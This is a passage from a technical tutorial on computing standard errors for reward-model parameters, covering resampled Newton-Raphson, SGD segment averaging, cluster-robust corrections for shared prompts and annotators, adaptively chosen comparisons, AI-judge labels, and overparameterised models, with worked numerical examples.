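The rescaled long-run variance works only if training runs long enough for the iterates to lose their dependence on earlier values. In a nearly flat direction, such as that of the rare feature, this takes thousands of updates. *Inference by Stochastic Optimization* (Forneron and Ng, 2020) avoids this problem by using the curvature of each batch as well as its gradient in the update, which makes errors shrink at the same rate in every direction. The ordinary standard deviation of the iterates, multiplied by one known number, is then a bootstrap standard error.

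Forneron and Ng call the method a free-lunch bootstrap because the estimate and its standard error come from the same run. Earlier shortcuts to the bootstrap had to start from a converged estimate. *Estimation and Inference by Stochastic Optimization* (Forneron, 2022) develops the method further, including a version that approximates the curvature instead of computing it.

### The algorithm

For a reward model, the procedure is:

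1. Draw m comparisons at random, with replacement, from the n in the file.
2. Compute the average gradient g of the loss on this batch at the current θ, and the batch's Hessian H_b, the matrix of second derivatives.
3. Move from θ to θ − γH_b⁻¹g, where γ is a fixed step size above 0 and no greater than 1.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early values as a burn-in, and average the rest to get the estimate.
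5. Multiply the standard deviation of the remaining values by √(m/(nφ)), where φ = γ/(2 − γ). The result is the standard error.

The third step is a fraction γ of a Newton-Raphson step, so the procedure is called resampled Newton-Raphson. For an interval that doesn't assume normality, a developer can multiply every draw's distance from the average by the same factor and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rescaled draws.

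### Where the factor φ comes from

The derivation is exact for least squares, where the loss on each batch is quadratic. Let θ̂_b be the value that minimises the loss on the current batch. The batch gradient at θ is then H_b(θ − θ̂_b), and multiplying it by H_b⁻¹ leaves θ − θ̂_b. So the new value is

θ_new = (1 − γ)θ + γθ̂_b.

Subtracting the full-sample fit θ̂_n from both sides gives

θ_new − θ̂_n = (1 − γ)(θ − θ̂_n) + γ(θ̂_b − θ̂_n).

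The deviation after each update is 1 − γ times the last one plus γ times a fresh bootstrap deviation, because θ̂_b is what an ordinary bootstrap would get by refitting the model to m resampled observations. Its covariance around θ̂_n is about Σ/m, where Σ is the sandwich covariance. Once the draws have settled, their covariance V satisfies

V = (1 − γ)²V + γ²Σ/m, and so V = φΣ/m with φ = γ²/(1 − (1 − γ)²) = γ/(2 − γ).

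Multiplying V by m/(nφ) gives Σ/n, the squared standard error for a sample of n. The curvature has dropped out of the correction.

At γ = 1, φ is 1 and each draw is exactly one bootstrap estimate. At γ = 0.1, φ is 0.1/1.9 = 1/19, because each draw is a weighted average of many bootstrap estimates and so varies less than a single one. A footnote in Forneron's 2022 paper lists values of 1/φ as φ. Using 19 instead of 1/19 would make the standard error 19 times too small.

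A smaller γ also makes successive draws more alike. At γ = 0.1, a run of 1,000 draws estimates a standard deviation about as precisely as 105 independent draws would, so the standard error is typically off by 7%. The error from the starting point shrinks quickly, however, with less than 0.003% of it left after 100 updates, for well-determined and poorly determined parameters alike.

### Why plain gradient steps fail

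Without the inverse Hessian, the deviation in a direction with curvature h shrinks by a factor of 1 − γh at each update instead of 1 − γ. The same derivation gives a correction of γh/(2 − γh), which varies by direction. The table shows the effect on the two one-feature models with n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, using the linear approximation.

| Update | Feature | Spread of the draws | Multiplier needed | Correct standard error |
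|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Common | 0.0071 | 3.25 | 0.0231 |
| Gradient | Rare | 0.0071 | 32.7 | 0.231 |
| Newton | Common | 0.0168 | 1.38 | 0.0231 |
| Newton | Rare | 0.168 | 1.38 | 0.231 |

Gradient steps give the two features the same spread, as they do in ordinary training. A developer who used the common feature's multiplier for both would report a standard error of 0.023 for the rare feature, a tenth of the correct value. Newton steps preserve the tenfold difference between the features' standard errors, so one multiplier is correct for both. Forneron and Ng show that preconditioning the gradient in other ways (multiplying it by a matrix before each step) still gives a consistent estimate, but the draws can't be used for inference in the same way.

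Adding a small constant c to the diagonal of the Hessian, a common way to stabilise Newton's method, brings the problem back. The constant barely changes steps in steep directions but shortens steps in flat ones. With c = 0.01, the usual rescaling gives 0.0225 for the common feature, which is nearly right, and 0.090 for the rare feature, which is less than half the correct value. The stabilised method would therefore make the least certain parameters look much more certain than they are.

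### Batch size and other conditions

The Bradley-Terry loss isn't quadratic, so its draws follow the least-squares formula only approximately. Forneron and Ng prove that the approximation is good enough in large samples under these conditions:

- **Strong convexity.** The loss is strongly convex both on the full dataset and on every resampled batch.
- **Smoothness.** The Hessian changes gradually with θ, and the batch gradients and Hessians approach those of the full dataset as m grows.
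- **Large batches and many draws.** Both m and the number of draws must be much larger than √n.
- **A suitable step size.** γ must be small enough for the updates to converge from the starting point.

The batch-size condition rules out the small minibatches that let stochastic gradient descent use little compute per step. The condition is needed because the average of the draws has a bias of order 1/m, which must be small compared with a standard error of order 1/√n. For the common feature, the bias at γ = 1 is about −1.33/m. With batches of 100, which is √n for 10,000 comparisons, the average is 0.013 too low, or more than half a standard error. Batches of 1,000 reduce this to 0.0013.

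Even batches of 1,000 contain only about ten comparisons that bear on the rare feature. Its estimated standard error is roughly 0.25 instead of 0.231, which is close enough for most purposes. But in about 1 in 25 runs of 1,000 updates, at least one batch contains no such comparison, so that batch's Hessian is zero and the Newton step is undefined. About 72% of batches of 32 would have this problem.

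The step-size condition matters because Newton's method can overshoot. Suppose training of the one-feature model starts at θ = 4, where the logistic function is nearly flat. A full Newton step on the whole dataset moves θ to −9.1, and the next moves it to nearly 7,000. With a step size of γ = 0.1, the first two steps move θ to 2.69 and 2.37, and it then approaches its target of 1.10 smoothly.

Forneron and Ng consider correctly specified models, but they need this assumption only for the generalized method of moments. For a likelihood such as Bradley-Terry, resampling reproduces the actual variation in the gradients, so the rescaled covariance estimates the sandwich rather than the shortcut H⁻¹/n. The method can also allow for some kinds of dependence if the developer resamples whole clusters.

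### Accuracy and run times

Forneron and Ng report that in simulations and applications, their standard errors closely matched those from the conventional bootstrap and from formulas, with much less computation. The largest time saving they describe is in *Estimation and Inference by Stochastic Optimization: Three Examples* (2021), which applies the method to a standard economic model of demand for competing products. The ordinary bootstrap took nearly five hours, resampled Newton just over one hour, and the quasi-Newton version 15 minutes.

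Forneron also applies the method to probit models, which are closely related to logistic regression. One has 753 observations, so a batch should have far more than √753, or about 27. With batches of 200 and γ = 0.1, the draws' standard deviation would have to be multiplied by √(200 × 19/753), or 2.25. In a larger probit, with 334 parameters, Forneron compares the method with stochastic gradient descent and with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws parameter values from a Bayesian posterior. A Hessian of that size has only 55,945 distinct entries, so inverting it at every update is easy.

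A single run can also make many passes over the data. For example, a thousand batches of 1,000 comparisons amount to 100 passes over a file of 10,000. In a run of that length, the random choice of batches adds only about 1% to the variance of the estimate. In general, it adds a fraction 1/P for any run of P passes with independent draws.

### The cost of the Hessian

A Hessian for d parameters has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and inverting it takes roughly d³ arithmetic operations. The table gives the memory and time required for a reward model with 4,096 trainable last-layer weights and for one with all 7 billion parameters trainable. The memory figures are based on four bytes per entry, and the times are for a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, about the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers.

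| Trainable parameters | Distinct entries | Storage | Operations per inversion | Time per inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 34 megabytes | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | Less than a microsecond |
| 7 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 98 exabytes | 3.4 × 10²⁹ | About 11,000 years |

A single graphics processor can perform a thousand such inversions for the last-layer model in minutes, so the number of comparisons is a more serious constraint than computation. Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix to the Hessian, giving it curvature in only one new direction at most, so a batch must contain at least 4,096 different comparisons before its Hessian has an inverse. Because resampling produces repeats, this takes about 5,300 draws from a file of 10,000, even if every comparison supplies a new direction. The condition that m be much larger than √n greatly understates the batch size required, since √n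 is only 100 here.

The quasi-Newton version avoids calculating second derivatives by estimating the curvature from how much the gradient changes when the parameters change. Each pair of changes is called a secant, and Forneron notes that the method needs at least d of them. For the last-layer model, 4,096 secants contain about 34 million numbers, which is manageable. With 7 billion parameters, the method would need at least 7 billion secants, each with two vectors of 7 billion numbers, which would take even more storage than the Hessian.

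For a last-layer model, the plug-in sandwich is usually a better choice than resampled Newton. It needs the same kind of matrix but inverts it once, at the end of training, instead of a thousand times. It can also use all n comparisons, so the matrix is less likely to be singular than one computed from a batch. Resampled Newton is more useful when the gradient covariance S is hard to calculate, as in models that economists fit by simulation or in several dependent stages.

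### Averaging segments of an ordinary run

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference using SGD*, obtain bootstrap-like draws without a Hessian. They run stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size γ on minibatches drawn with replacement. After a burn-in, they average a segment of t consecutive iterates, discard the next few to reduce correlation, and repeat. They use the average of the segment means as the estimate. For ordinary minibatches of size m, they multiply each segment mean's difference from this estimate by √(mt/n).

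The scaling follows from the Polyak-Ruppert theorem. A segment mean has covariance of about Σ/(mt) around θ̂_n, and multiplying this by mt/n gives Σ/n. If each segment is one pass long, mt equals n and the multiplier is 1, so the method reduces to the one-pass windows that Mandt and colleagues consider. Because the scaling allows other lengths, the developer can use longer segments when the iterates depend on earlier values for longer.

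Li and colleagues bound the error in the estimated covariance by a constant times

√γ + √(1/(tγ) + tγ²).

For the bound to go to zero, γ must shrink and the segment length must grow faster than 1/γ but more slowly than 1/γ². Their simulations suggest that the upper limit on t isn't needed and that larger constant steps work at least as well. The bound also doesn't apply directly to logistic regression, which isn't strongly convex, so they add a positive constant to the average loss and minimise half the square of the result. This objective has the same minimiser and satisfies the theorem's conditions.

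The experiments used ordinary stochastic gradient descent with minibatches of 4 to fit logistic regressions with 10 features and 1,000 observations. Each interval used 200 segment means, with 100 iterates discarded between segments. Each experiment was repeated 500 times. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals when the features were independent.

| Step size | 100 iterates per segment | 500 iterates | 2,500 iterates |
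|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 0.02 | 61.0% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 0.004 | 31.2% | 59.6% | 86.0% |

Segment averaging did as well as the ordinary bootstrap, which had 93.2% coverage, when the step size was large and the segments were long. Its coverage depends almost entirely on the step size multiplied by the segment length. For example, segments of 100 iterates at a step size of 0.1, 500 at 0.02 and 2,500 at 0.004 all give a product of 10, and all have coverage between 86% and 87.2%.

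The linear theory explains this pattern. The two classes in the simulation hardly differ, so the predicted probabilities are close to one half and the curvature is about 0.25 in every direction. The correlation between iterates then falls by a factor of e every 40, 200 or 1,000 updates at the three step sizes. In a segment of 100 iterates at the smallest step size, the parameters barely move relative to their full range, so the theory predicts coverage of 33%, close to the observed 31.2%.

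Equal curvature also makes the simulation an easy test, because one segment length suits every parameter. In the one-feature models at γ = 0.1, the correlation lasts about a hundred times longer for the rare feature than for the common one. To match the setting in which Li and colleagues found 93.7% coverage, segments would need to be about 670 updates long for the common feature and 67,000 for the rare one. With minibatches of 32, 200 segments would take about 430 passes over 10,000 comparisons for the common feature and 43,000 for the rare one. Segment averaging doesn't require the Hessian, but it needs far more training in flat directions.

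Li and colleagues also use the draws to put intervals on predictions. They trained a classifier with 784 pixel features to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then altered an image of a zero to mislead it. The predicted log-odds that the image was a one were 16.5, which is near-certainty, but the 95% interval ran from −10.9 to 30.5. The predicted probability alone would not have shown that the data barely supported it.

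### Minibatch noise as a bootstrap estimate

Each minibatch is a small resample of the data, so gradients vary between minibatches roughly as they would between new datasets. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) formalize this connection in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At each point on the training path, they multiply the covariance of the minibatch gradients by the minibatch size. They prove that, for a fixed number of updates, the sum of these matrices approaches the corresponding sum for the population as the dataset grows.

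They use the result to explain why models trained with stochastic gradient descent often perform better on new data than models trained with full-dataset gradient descent. In their analysis, the expected gap between population and training loss depends on how far the solution would move if one training example were replaced. They call this movement algorithmic variability, but it comes from a change in the data, so it is a form of sampling uncertainty. Minibatch noise estimates one part of an upper bound on this movement, and stochastic gradient descent tends to avoid regions where that noise is large.

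Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter problem whose training loss has a deep, broad minimum that exists only because of chance in the sample. Stochastic gradient descent usually settled in a different minimum with less gradient noise. Its average test loss was 5.33, compared with more than 10 for both ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with added noise that didn't depend on the data.

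Near θ*, minibatch noise estimates S, the middle matrix in the sandwich formula H⁻¹SH⁻¹. A standard error also needs the H⁻¹ on both sides. Without it, the rare feature would look better determined than the common one.

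## What if the comparisons are not independent?

Every standard error so far assumes that the comparisons are independent. When comparisons share a prompt, a response or an annotator, their errors tend to be positively correlated, so averaging removes less noise than the formulas assume and the reported standard error is usually too small. Most preference datasets have this problem because collecting several judgments per prompt and many per annotator is much cheaper than finding a new prompt and a new person for each comparison.

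### Pairs from one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for InstructGPT faster by showing labelers between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt and asking for a ranking. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs, minus any ties. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They point out that each response can contribute to K − 1 updates, so the model trains on the same responses repeatedly in one pass.

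They therefore kept all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch and averaged their losses. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response only once. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Lambert's textbook describes this grouping as typical practice.

The pairs in a ranking constrain one another. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, and the third pair adds no new judgment. To see the effect on the standard error, suppose that the K responses are equally good and every order is equally likely. Let x_i be the value of some last-layer feature in response i, and R_i the response's position in the ranking. Response i wins K − R_i pairs and loses R_i − 1, so the prompt's gradients for this feature add up to

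Σ x_i(R_i − (K + 1)/2).

For a random order, the variance of this sum is QK(K + 1)/12, where Q is the sum of squared deviations of the x_i from their mean. If each pair were a separate coin flip, the variance would be QK/4. The first variance is (K + 1)/3 times the second, whatever the feature. A standard error that treats the pairs as independent is therefore too small by a factor of 1.3 for rankings of 4 responses and 1.8 for rankings of 9. The nominal 95% intervals then cover the true value only 87% and 72% of the time, respectively.

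### The inflation factor

A simple formula covers other kinds of shared error. Suppose a cluster contains k comparisons, each gradient has variance s, and any two gradients have correlation ρ. The sum of the k gradients has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

ks + k(k − 1)ρs = ks[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The inflation factor, shown in square brackets, is 4.5 when k = 36 and ρ = 0.1. A standard error that assumes independence is then too small by a factor of 2.1, and a 95% interval built from it covers the target about 64% of the time. In the one-feature example, 10,000 comparisons in clusters of 36 would give about as much information as 2,200 independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.049 instead of 0.023.

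In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that even a very small correlation within clusters can cause large errors when the clusters are large. If that correlation is ρ, data from G clusters never carry more information than G/ρ independent comparisons, however large the clusters grow.

The relevant correlation is between gradients, which depend on how far each outcome departs from the model's prediction. In the earlier mixture of prompts, the fitted model predicts a 75% win rate for every prompt, but the true rate is 95% for some and 55% for others. If independent annotators judge ten pairs for each prompt, the ten outcomes still share that prompt's departure from 75%, so their gradients are correlated. The correlation is 0.2²/0.1875, or about 0.21, and the inflation factor is 2.9.

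Dependence can also make the standard error too large. Suppose some annotators favour whichever response appears first, and the developer shows the response with the feature first in exactly half of each annotator's comparisons. The habit raises the feature's win rate in that half and lowers it in the other. The two effects cancel within each annotator, but the formula for independent comparisons counts them as noise. However, designs this well balanced are rare.

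### How recent datasets share prompts and annotators

Several pairs often share a response as well as a prompt. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Most of the prompts (95.8%) have just one accepted response, usually paired with two or three different rejected ones. If the accepted response is better than its features suggest, the model underestimates its chance of winning in every one of those pairs. But with only 2.4 pairs per prompt on average, even a correlation of 0.5 between the errors on pairs from the same prompt would make the standard error too small by a factor of only about 1.3.

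Grouping labels by annotator produces much larger clusters. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref dataset, which has 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts. Each pair has two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers, and the 227 annotators gave an average of 184 labels each. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has 821 judgments from 87 participants, or about 9 each.

An annotator's judgments reflect the same tastes and habits, such as a liking for long answers, but contain a lot of momentary noise. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware* study repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same response as before 68% of the time. If they chose each side about equally often, the correlation between two judgments of the same pair by the same person is about 0.36. The correlation between judgments of different pairs is presumably much lower.

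None of these sources reports a gradient correlation, so the correlations in this table are only illustrative. The InstructGPT row assumes that each of the 33,000 prompts went to one of the 40 labelers and treats each ranking as one observation.

| Data and cluster | Average cluster size | Assumed ρ | Inflation factor | Coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, by prompt | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 93% |
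| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by participant | 9.4 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 93% |
| MultiPref, by annotator | 184 | 0.02 | 4.7 | 64% |
| InstructGPT, by labeler | 825 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 48% |

If the correlation between rankings by the same labeler were 0.01, the InstructGPT rankings from 40 labelers could never provide more information about people in general than 4,000 independent rankings would, however many rankings each labeler made. To learn more about people in general, the laboratory would need more labelers.

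This limit applies only if the 40 labelers are a sample from a larger population. If the lab wants to know what these particular people prefer, and would hire them again for any new dataset, their tastes don't vary between repetitions, so the standard error shouldn't include them.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

The main repair is to add up the gradients within each cluster before squaring them. Let s_g be the sum of the gradients in cluster g at the fitted parameters, and H_n the sum of the second derivatives over all comparisons. The cluster-robust covariance, which MacKinnon and colleagues give for models fitted by maximum likelihood, is

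Cov(θ̂_n) ≈ H_n⁻¹(Σ s_g s_gᵀ)H_n⁻¹.

If every cluster has one comparison, this is the ordinary sandwich. Otherwise, the squared sums also include products of different comparisons' gradients, which account for the correlation without an estimate of ρ. In the one-feature example, a lost comparison has a gradient of 0.75. Three losses on the same prompt contribute 2.25² = 5.06 to the middle matrix, but would contribute only 3 × 0.75² = 1.69 if treated separately.

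The standard error formula has to use the same weights as the training loss. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over the pairs within each prompt, which gives every prompt the same weight. Summing over pairs instead gives a prompt with nine responses six times the weight of a prompt with four. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the two losses can have different target parameters.

A similar fix for the bootstrap is to resample whole prompts or annotators instead of single comparisons. For a multiplier bootstrap, a developer can draw one random weight per cluster and apply it to every observation in that cluster, as *Rectified Linear Unit Regression* (2026) does for people in the same household. *Estimation and Inference by Stochastic Optimization* calls the same change to resampled Newton straightforward, but the batch size and sample size in the correction factor must then be numbers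 of clusters.

All these corrections require knowing which comparisons belong to the same cluster. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021), which describes how to compute results without storing individual records, notes that the cluster bootstrap requires linking records from the same cluster. Preference data often consist only of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. A developer can group those records by prompt, but can group them by annotator only if the file also identifies who made each choice.

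### Clusters in minibatches

For standard errors computed from the iterates, each minibatch must consist of whole clusters. If a developer instead shuffles clustered comparisons individually and makes one pass, two comparisons from the same prompt can land anywhere, so every two positions in the sequence have the same tiny correlation. These correlations add up to the full inflation factor over the pass. But they move all the batch means up or down together, and the batch-means method estimates the variance from the differences between those means. The estimate therefore misses the inflation, even in a longer run.

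Ouyang and colleagues kept each prompt's pairs together to prevent overfitting. This also accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same prompt, because the minibatch noise then reflects the variation between whole rankings. The noise still doesn't reflect the dependence between rankings by the same labeler, because those rankings are scattered across the pass. Prompts from the same customer may also be related. Ouyang and colleagues limited each customer to 200 prompts and put all of a customer's prompts in either the training or the validation set.

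For repeated passes, Chen and colleagues extend *SLIM* to clustered data. At each update, their algorithm draws whole clusters with replacement. It multiplies each cluster's total by G/n, so that the average over clusters equals the average over all n observations. They prove that the sampling and algorithmic errors are still independent in the limit. For a reward model with exact gradients, the covariance becomes

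Cov(θ̄_T) ≈ Σ_c(1/G + 1/(mT)),

where Σ_c is the sandwich built from the scaled cluster gradients and m is the number of clusters per minibatch. The rescaled long-run variance needs the same change. A developer who draws whole 36-pair rankings but still puts the number of pairs in place of G gets a standard error about six times too small.

The result requires independent clusters whose number grows with the dataset, and no cluster may be larger than a fixed multiple of the average size. Chen and colleagues' application to graduates' first jobs uses 32,430 clusters, defined by state, graduation year and major, with 32 in each minibatch.

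### Choosing clusters when there are few of them

Clusters can nest, as when one customer writes several prompts and each prompt has several pairs. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that clustering at too fine a level leaves out real correlations, and that the problem gets worse as the clusters grow. Clustering at too coarse a level makes the variance estimate noisier and, if there are few clusters, can also make intervals too narrow. They discuss the rule of thumb of using the level with the largest standard error, which is usually safe but can make intervals wider than necessary.

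No number of clusters is always enough. In favourable cases, intervals from the usual formula and Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters. In unfavourable cases, they can be unreliable with 200 or more. In an extreme simulation with 201 clusters, one of which contained half the sample, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis nearly 50% of the time. A preference dataset in which a few annotators label most of the comparisons could have a similar problem.

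A rare feature can also have too few clusters even when the dataset has plenty. Suppose all the comparisons that bear on the feature come from one annotator. Fitting makes the total gradient for that parameter zero, and that total is the annotator's summed gradient. In the one-feature model, the cluster-robust standard error would therefore be zero. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same failure in studies where only one cluster receives a treatment, and report that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

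They recommend a jackknife, which refits the model without each cluster in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. It tends to be more reliable in linear regression, but it can still fail if only a few clusters contain the relevant information. They also caution that very little is known about how cluster-robust methods perform in finite samples for likelihood models such as the Bradley-Terry model.

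### Crossed prompts and annotators

In *Users as Annotators* (2025), the people who use a language model also choose between its responses. If each user judges only responses to their own prompts, clustering by user handles the dependence from both shared prompts and shared annotators. This dependence is harder to handle in MultiPref, because several annotators judge each prompt and each annotator judges many prompts. Two labels are independent only if they share neither a prompt nor an annotator.

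The middle matrix of the sandwich then has three parts:

S_prompts + S_annotators − S_both.

The developer computes the first part by summing gradients within each prompt, the second within each annotator, and the third within each combination of prompt and annotator. The developer subtracts the third because the first two both include the products of gradients that share a prompt and an annotator, including each gradient's own square.

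Suppose two MultiPref labels have a gradient correlation of 0.1 if they share a prompt and 0.02 if they share an annotator. The inflation factor is then about 1 + 0.69 + 3.67 = 5.4, so the 41,844 labels would carry about as much information as 7,800 independent ones. Clustering only by prompt would account for a factor of 1.7 and give 95% intervals with 73% coverage, while clustering only by annotator would account for 4.7 and give 93% coverage.

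Both dimensions need many clusters, and training on part of a dataset can quickly leave too few. To imitate typical data collection, *ResponseRank* draws one label per comparison and then adds whole annotators until it reaches the required size. A tenth of the training data would have only about 23 annotators.

The subtraction can also make the estimated matrix imply a negative variance. Omitting the third part prevents this and is valid in large samples under some assumptions. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the theory of two-way clustering as much harder than the one-way theory and still under development.

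A single training run can't produce this covariance from its iterates alone, because a minibatch of whole prompts contains only part of each annotator's work. With a last-layer model, the developer can instead compute the three sums after training.

### Comparisons chosen by an earlier model

Laboratories often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on responses from models they had already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) choose which two language models to compare on each new prompt, with probabilities that depend on all the earlier results and favour uncertain pairs.

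This kind of dependence need not inflate the variance. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the noise in each new judgment is independent of the past, the gradient at θ* has mean zero given everything that came before, including the choice of pair. The martingale argument behind the Polyak-Ruppert theorem therefore still applies, provided the average conditional covariance converges. A developer can then use the ordinary sandwich formula, with H and S averaged over the comparisons collected.

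The martingale argument doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate in small samples. Suppose a response wins half its comparisons in the population. The laboratory collects one comparison, and collects a second only if the response wins the first. The observed win rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5%. The number of wins minus the number expected still averages zero, as the argument implies, but dividing by a sample size that depends on the outcomes creates a bias. Even in a large dataset, this bias can affect responses that the selection rule drops early.

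The covariance may also not converge to a fixed value. If two responses are nearly tied, a lucky win early on may determine which of them the rule for choosing comparisons concentrates on for the rest of data collection. Datasets collected by repeating the same procedure would then contain different amounts of information about each response, and the estimates may not be close to normally distributed.

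If the model is wrong, θ* itself depends on which pairs people compare, which is a more basic problem. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, the fit ranks B first if all three pairs are equally common, although A narrowly beats both others. If the selection rule stops selecting the pair B and C, θ* for the new data ranks A first. No single θ then gives every gradient a mean of zero both before and after the change, and the final estimate is a mixture of the two targets that depends on when the rule changed.

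Roy and colleagues define the correct scores as the best fit to all pairs for a given prompt, regardless of how often the rule selects them, so the target stays the same when the selection frequencies change. They then correct for the bias caused by fitting the wrong model. Dividing each gradient by the probability of selecting its pair also gives a fixed target, provided the laboratory recorded those probabilities. However, pairs with very small probabilities make the estimate noisy.

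The choice of pairs matters in practice. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained the same base model on datasets that used different rules for selecting pairs. Random selection raised the model's RewardBench 2 score by 0.278, while a rule called MaxMin raised it by 0.318.

Martingale arguments also don't remove the need for clustering. If an annotator's earlier choices show a preference for long answers, the next gradient from that annotator no longer has mean zero given the past.

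### Labels from one AI judge

To reduce costs, *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a large language model as the judge instead of people. Every label shares that judge's errors, so the dataset is effectively one cluster. If people prefer worked examples 75% of the time and the judge picks them 80% of the time, the fitted score gap approaches ln 4 = 1.386 instead of ln 3 = 1.099. With 10,000 independently drawn comparisons, the standard error is 0.025, so the confidence interval lies far above the human value. A million labels would reduce the standard error to 0.0025, but the interval would still be centred near 1.386.

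When one judge labels every comparison, the ordinary interval can still be valid for that judge's own preferences, but no calculation on these labels can extend it to human preferences. The cluster-robust formula fails because the whole dataset is a single cluster. Its gradients sum to zero at the fitted parameters, so the estimated standard error is zero.

Some evidence suggests that errors specific to a judge are common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, often conflict with the scores of a specialised reward model. The conflicts don't show which of the two is wrong, or how strongly either one's errors correlate across prompts.

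With several judges, the laboratory could measure how much the fitted scores depend on the judge. With only three, though, a 95% interval based on the spread between judges needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96. Judges trained on similar data may also share errors that don't appear in their disagreements, and the laboratory can detect those only by collecting human labels for some of the same comparisons.

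## Which assumptions fail in an overparameterised reward model?

Independent comparisons satisfy only one condition of the Polyak-Ruppert theorem. The theorem also requires a single finite minimiser, an invertible curvature matrix H, and a number of parameters that stays fixed as data accumulate. A reward model with every layer trainable usually violates all three of these conditions. Developers also tend to train it with a different optimiser from the one the theorem assumes, and for far fewer updates than the theorem needs.

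### Many equally good parameter values

A neural network can produce exactly the same scores with different parameter values. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the scores unchanged.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, has a similar redundancy. It freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that any invertible r × r matrix Q can transform the two factors without changing their product, because (BQ)(Q⁻¹A) = BA. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts r² redundant parameters for each adapted matrix. With r = 16 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 256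 of the 131,072 trained parameters are redundant, and even one redundant direction makes H singular.

When every layer is trainable, the surplus is much larger. The 33,000 InstructGPT prompts had at most nine responses each, so they give at most 264,000 independent score gaps. A model with 6 billion parameters therefore has at least 5.9997 billion directions in which a small change leaves all those gaps unchanged to first order.

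Replacing the single parameter θ of the one-feature model with a product ab makes H singular at every minimum of the expected loss. A response with a worked example now scores ab, and every point on the curve ab = ln 3 is a minimum. At any of these points, H is 0.1875 times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is zero, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist and the sandwich H⁻¹SH⁻¹ is undefined.

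Dereich and Kassing (2019), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Averaging for Stable Manifolds*, prove a version of the theorem for this situation. They assume that the iterates converge to some point on a smooth set of minimisers, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the set. If θ̄° is the point of the set nearest to the average θ̄_T, then √T(θ̄_T − θ̄°) approaches a normal distribution with covariance H⁺SH⁺/m, where H⁺ inverts H in the perpendicular directions and is zero along the set. The rate is the same as in the classical theorem, but H and S are evaluated at the random point to which this run converges.

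The result gives no distribution for the position along the set. Nothing pulls the iterates back in that direction, so they typically wander further. This can also move their average off the set, because the average of two points on a curve usually lies off the curve. For example, the pairs (1, 1.099) and (2, 0.549) both give a score gap of ln 3, but their average gives 1.236, which is six standard errors too high at n = 10,000. To keep such errors negligible, Dereich and Kassing require the step size to shrink faster. Even for very smooth problems, the exponent a must lie between 3/4 and 1, whereas the classical theorem allows any value between 1/2 and 1.

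The loss is easier to predict than the parameters. Dereich and Kassing show that the averaged parameters' excess loss over the minimum shrinks like 1/T. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, their limit implies an expected excess of about k/(2n) after one pass, where k counts only the perpendicular directions because redundant ones don't add to the loss.

The optimiser affects which minimiser training reaches. In the product model, each update multiplies a² − b² by 1 − γ²g², where g is the minibatch average of the predicted probability minus the outcome. At γ = 0.1 and m = 32, this halves a² − b² in about 12,000 updates. The parameters drift towards a = b, the point on the curve where the gradients vary least. Lan and colleagues likewise found that stochastic gradient descent tends to avoid regions with noisy gradients.

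Adam, probably the most popular optimiser for neural networks, can drift to a different minimiser from plain stochastic gradient descent because it scales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies gradient noise with covariance proportional to H. Under that condition, Adam's drift stops only where no small move along the set of minimisers changes the sum of the square roots of H's diagonal entries. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards a small sum of the entries themselves. For example, if one minimiser has diagonal entries of 1 and 1 and another has 2.5 and 0.04, the first has the smaller plain sum (2 against 2.54), but the second has the smaller sum of square roots (1.78 against 2). Both minimisers fit the training population equally well, but they can score unfamiliar responses differently.

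### Separable labels and vanishing noise

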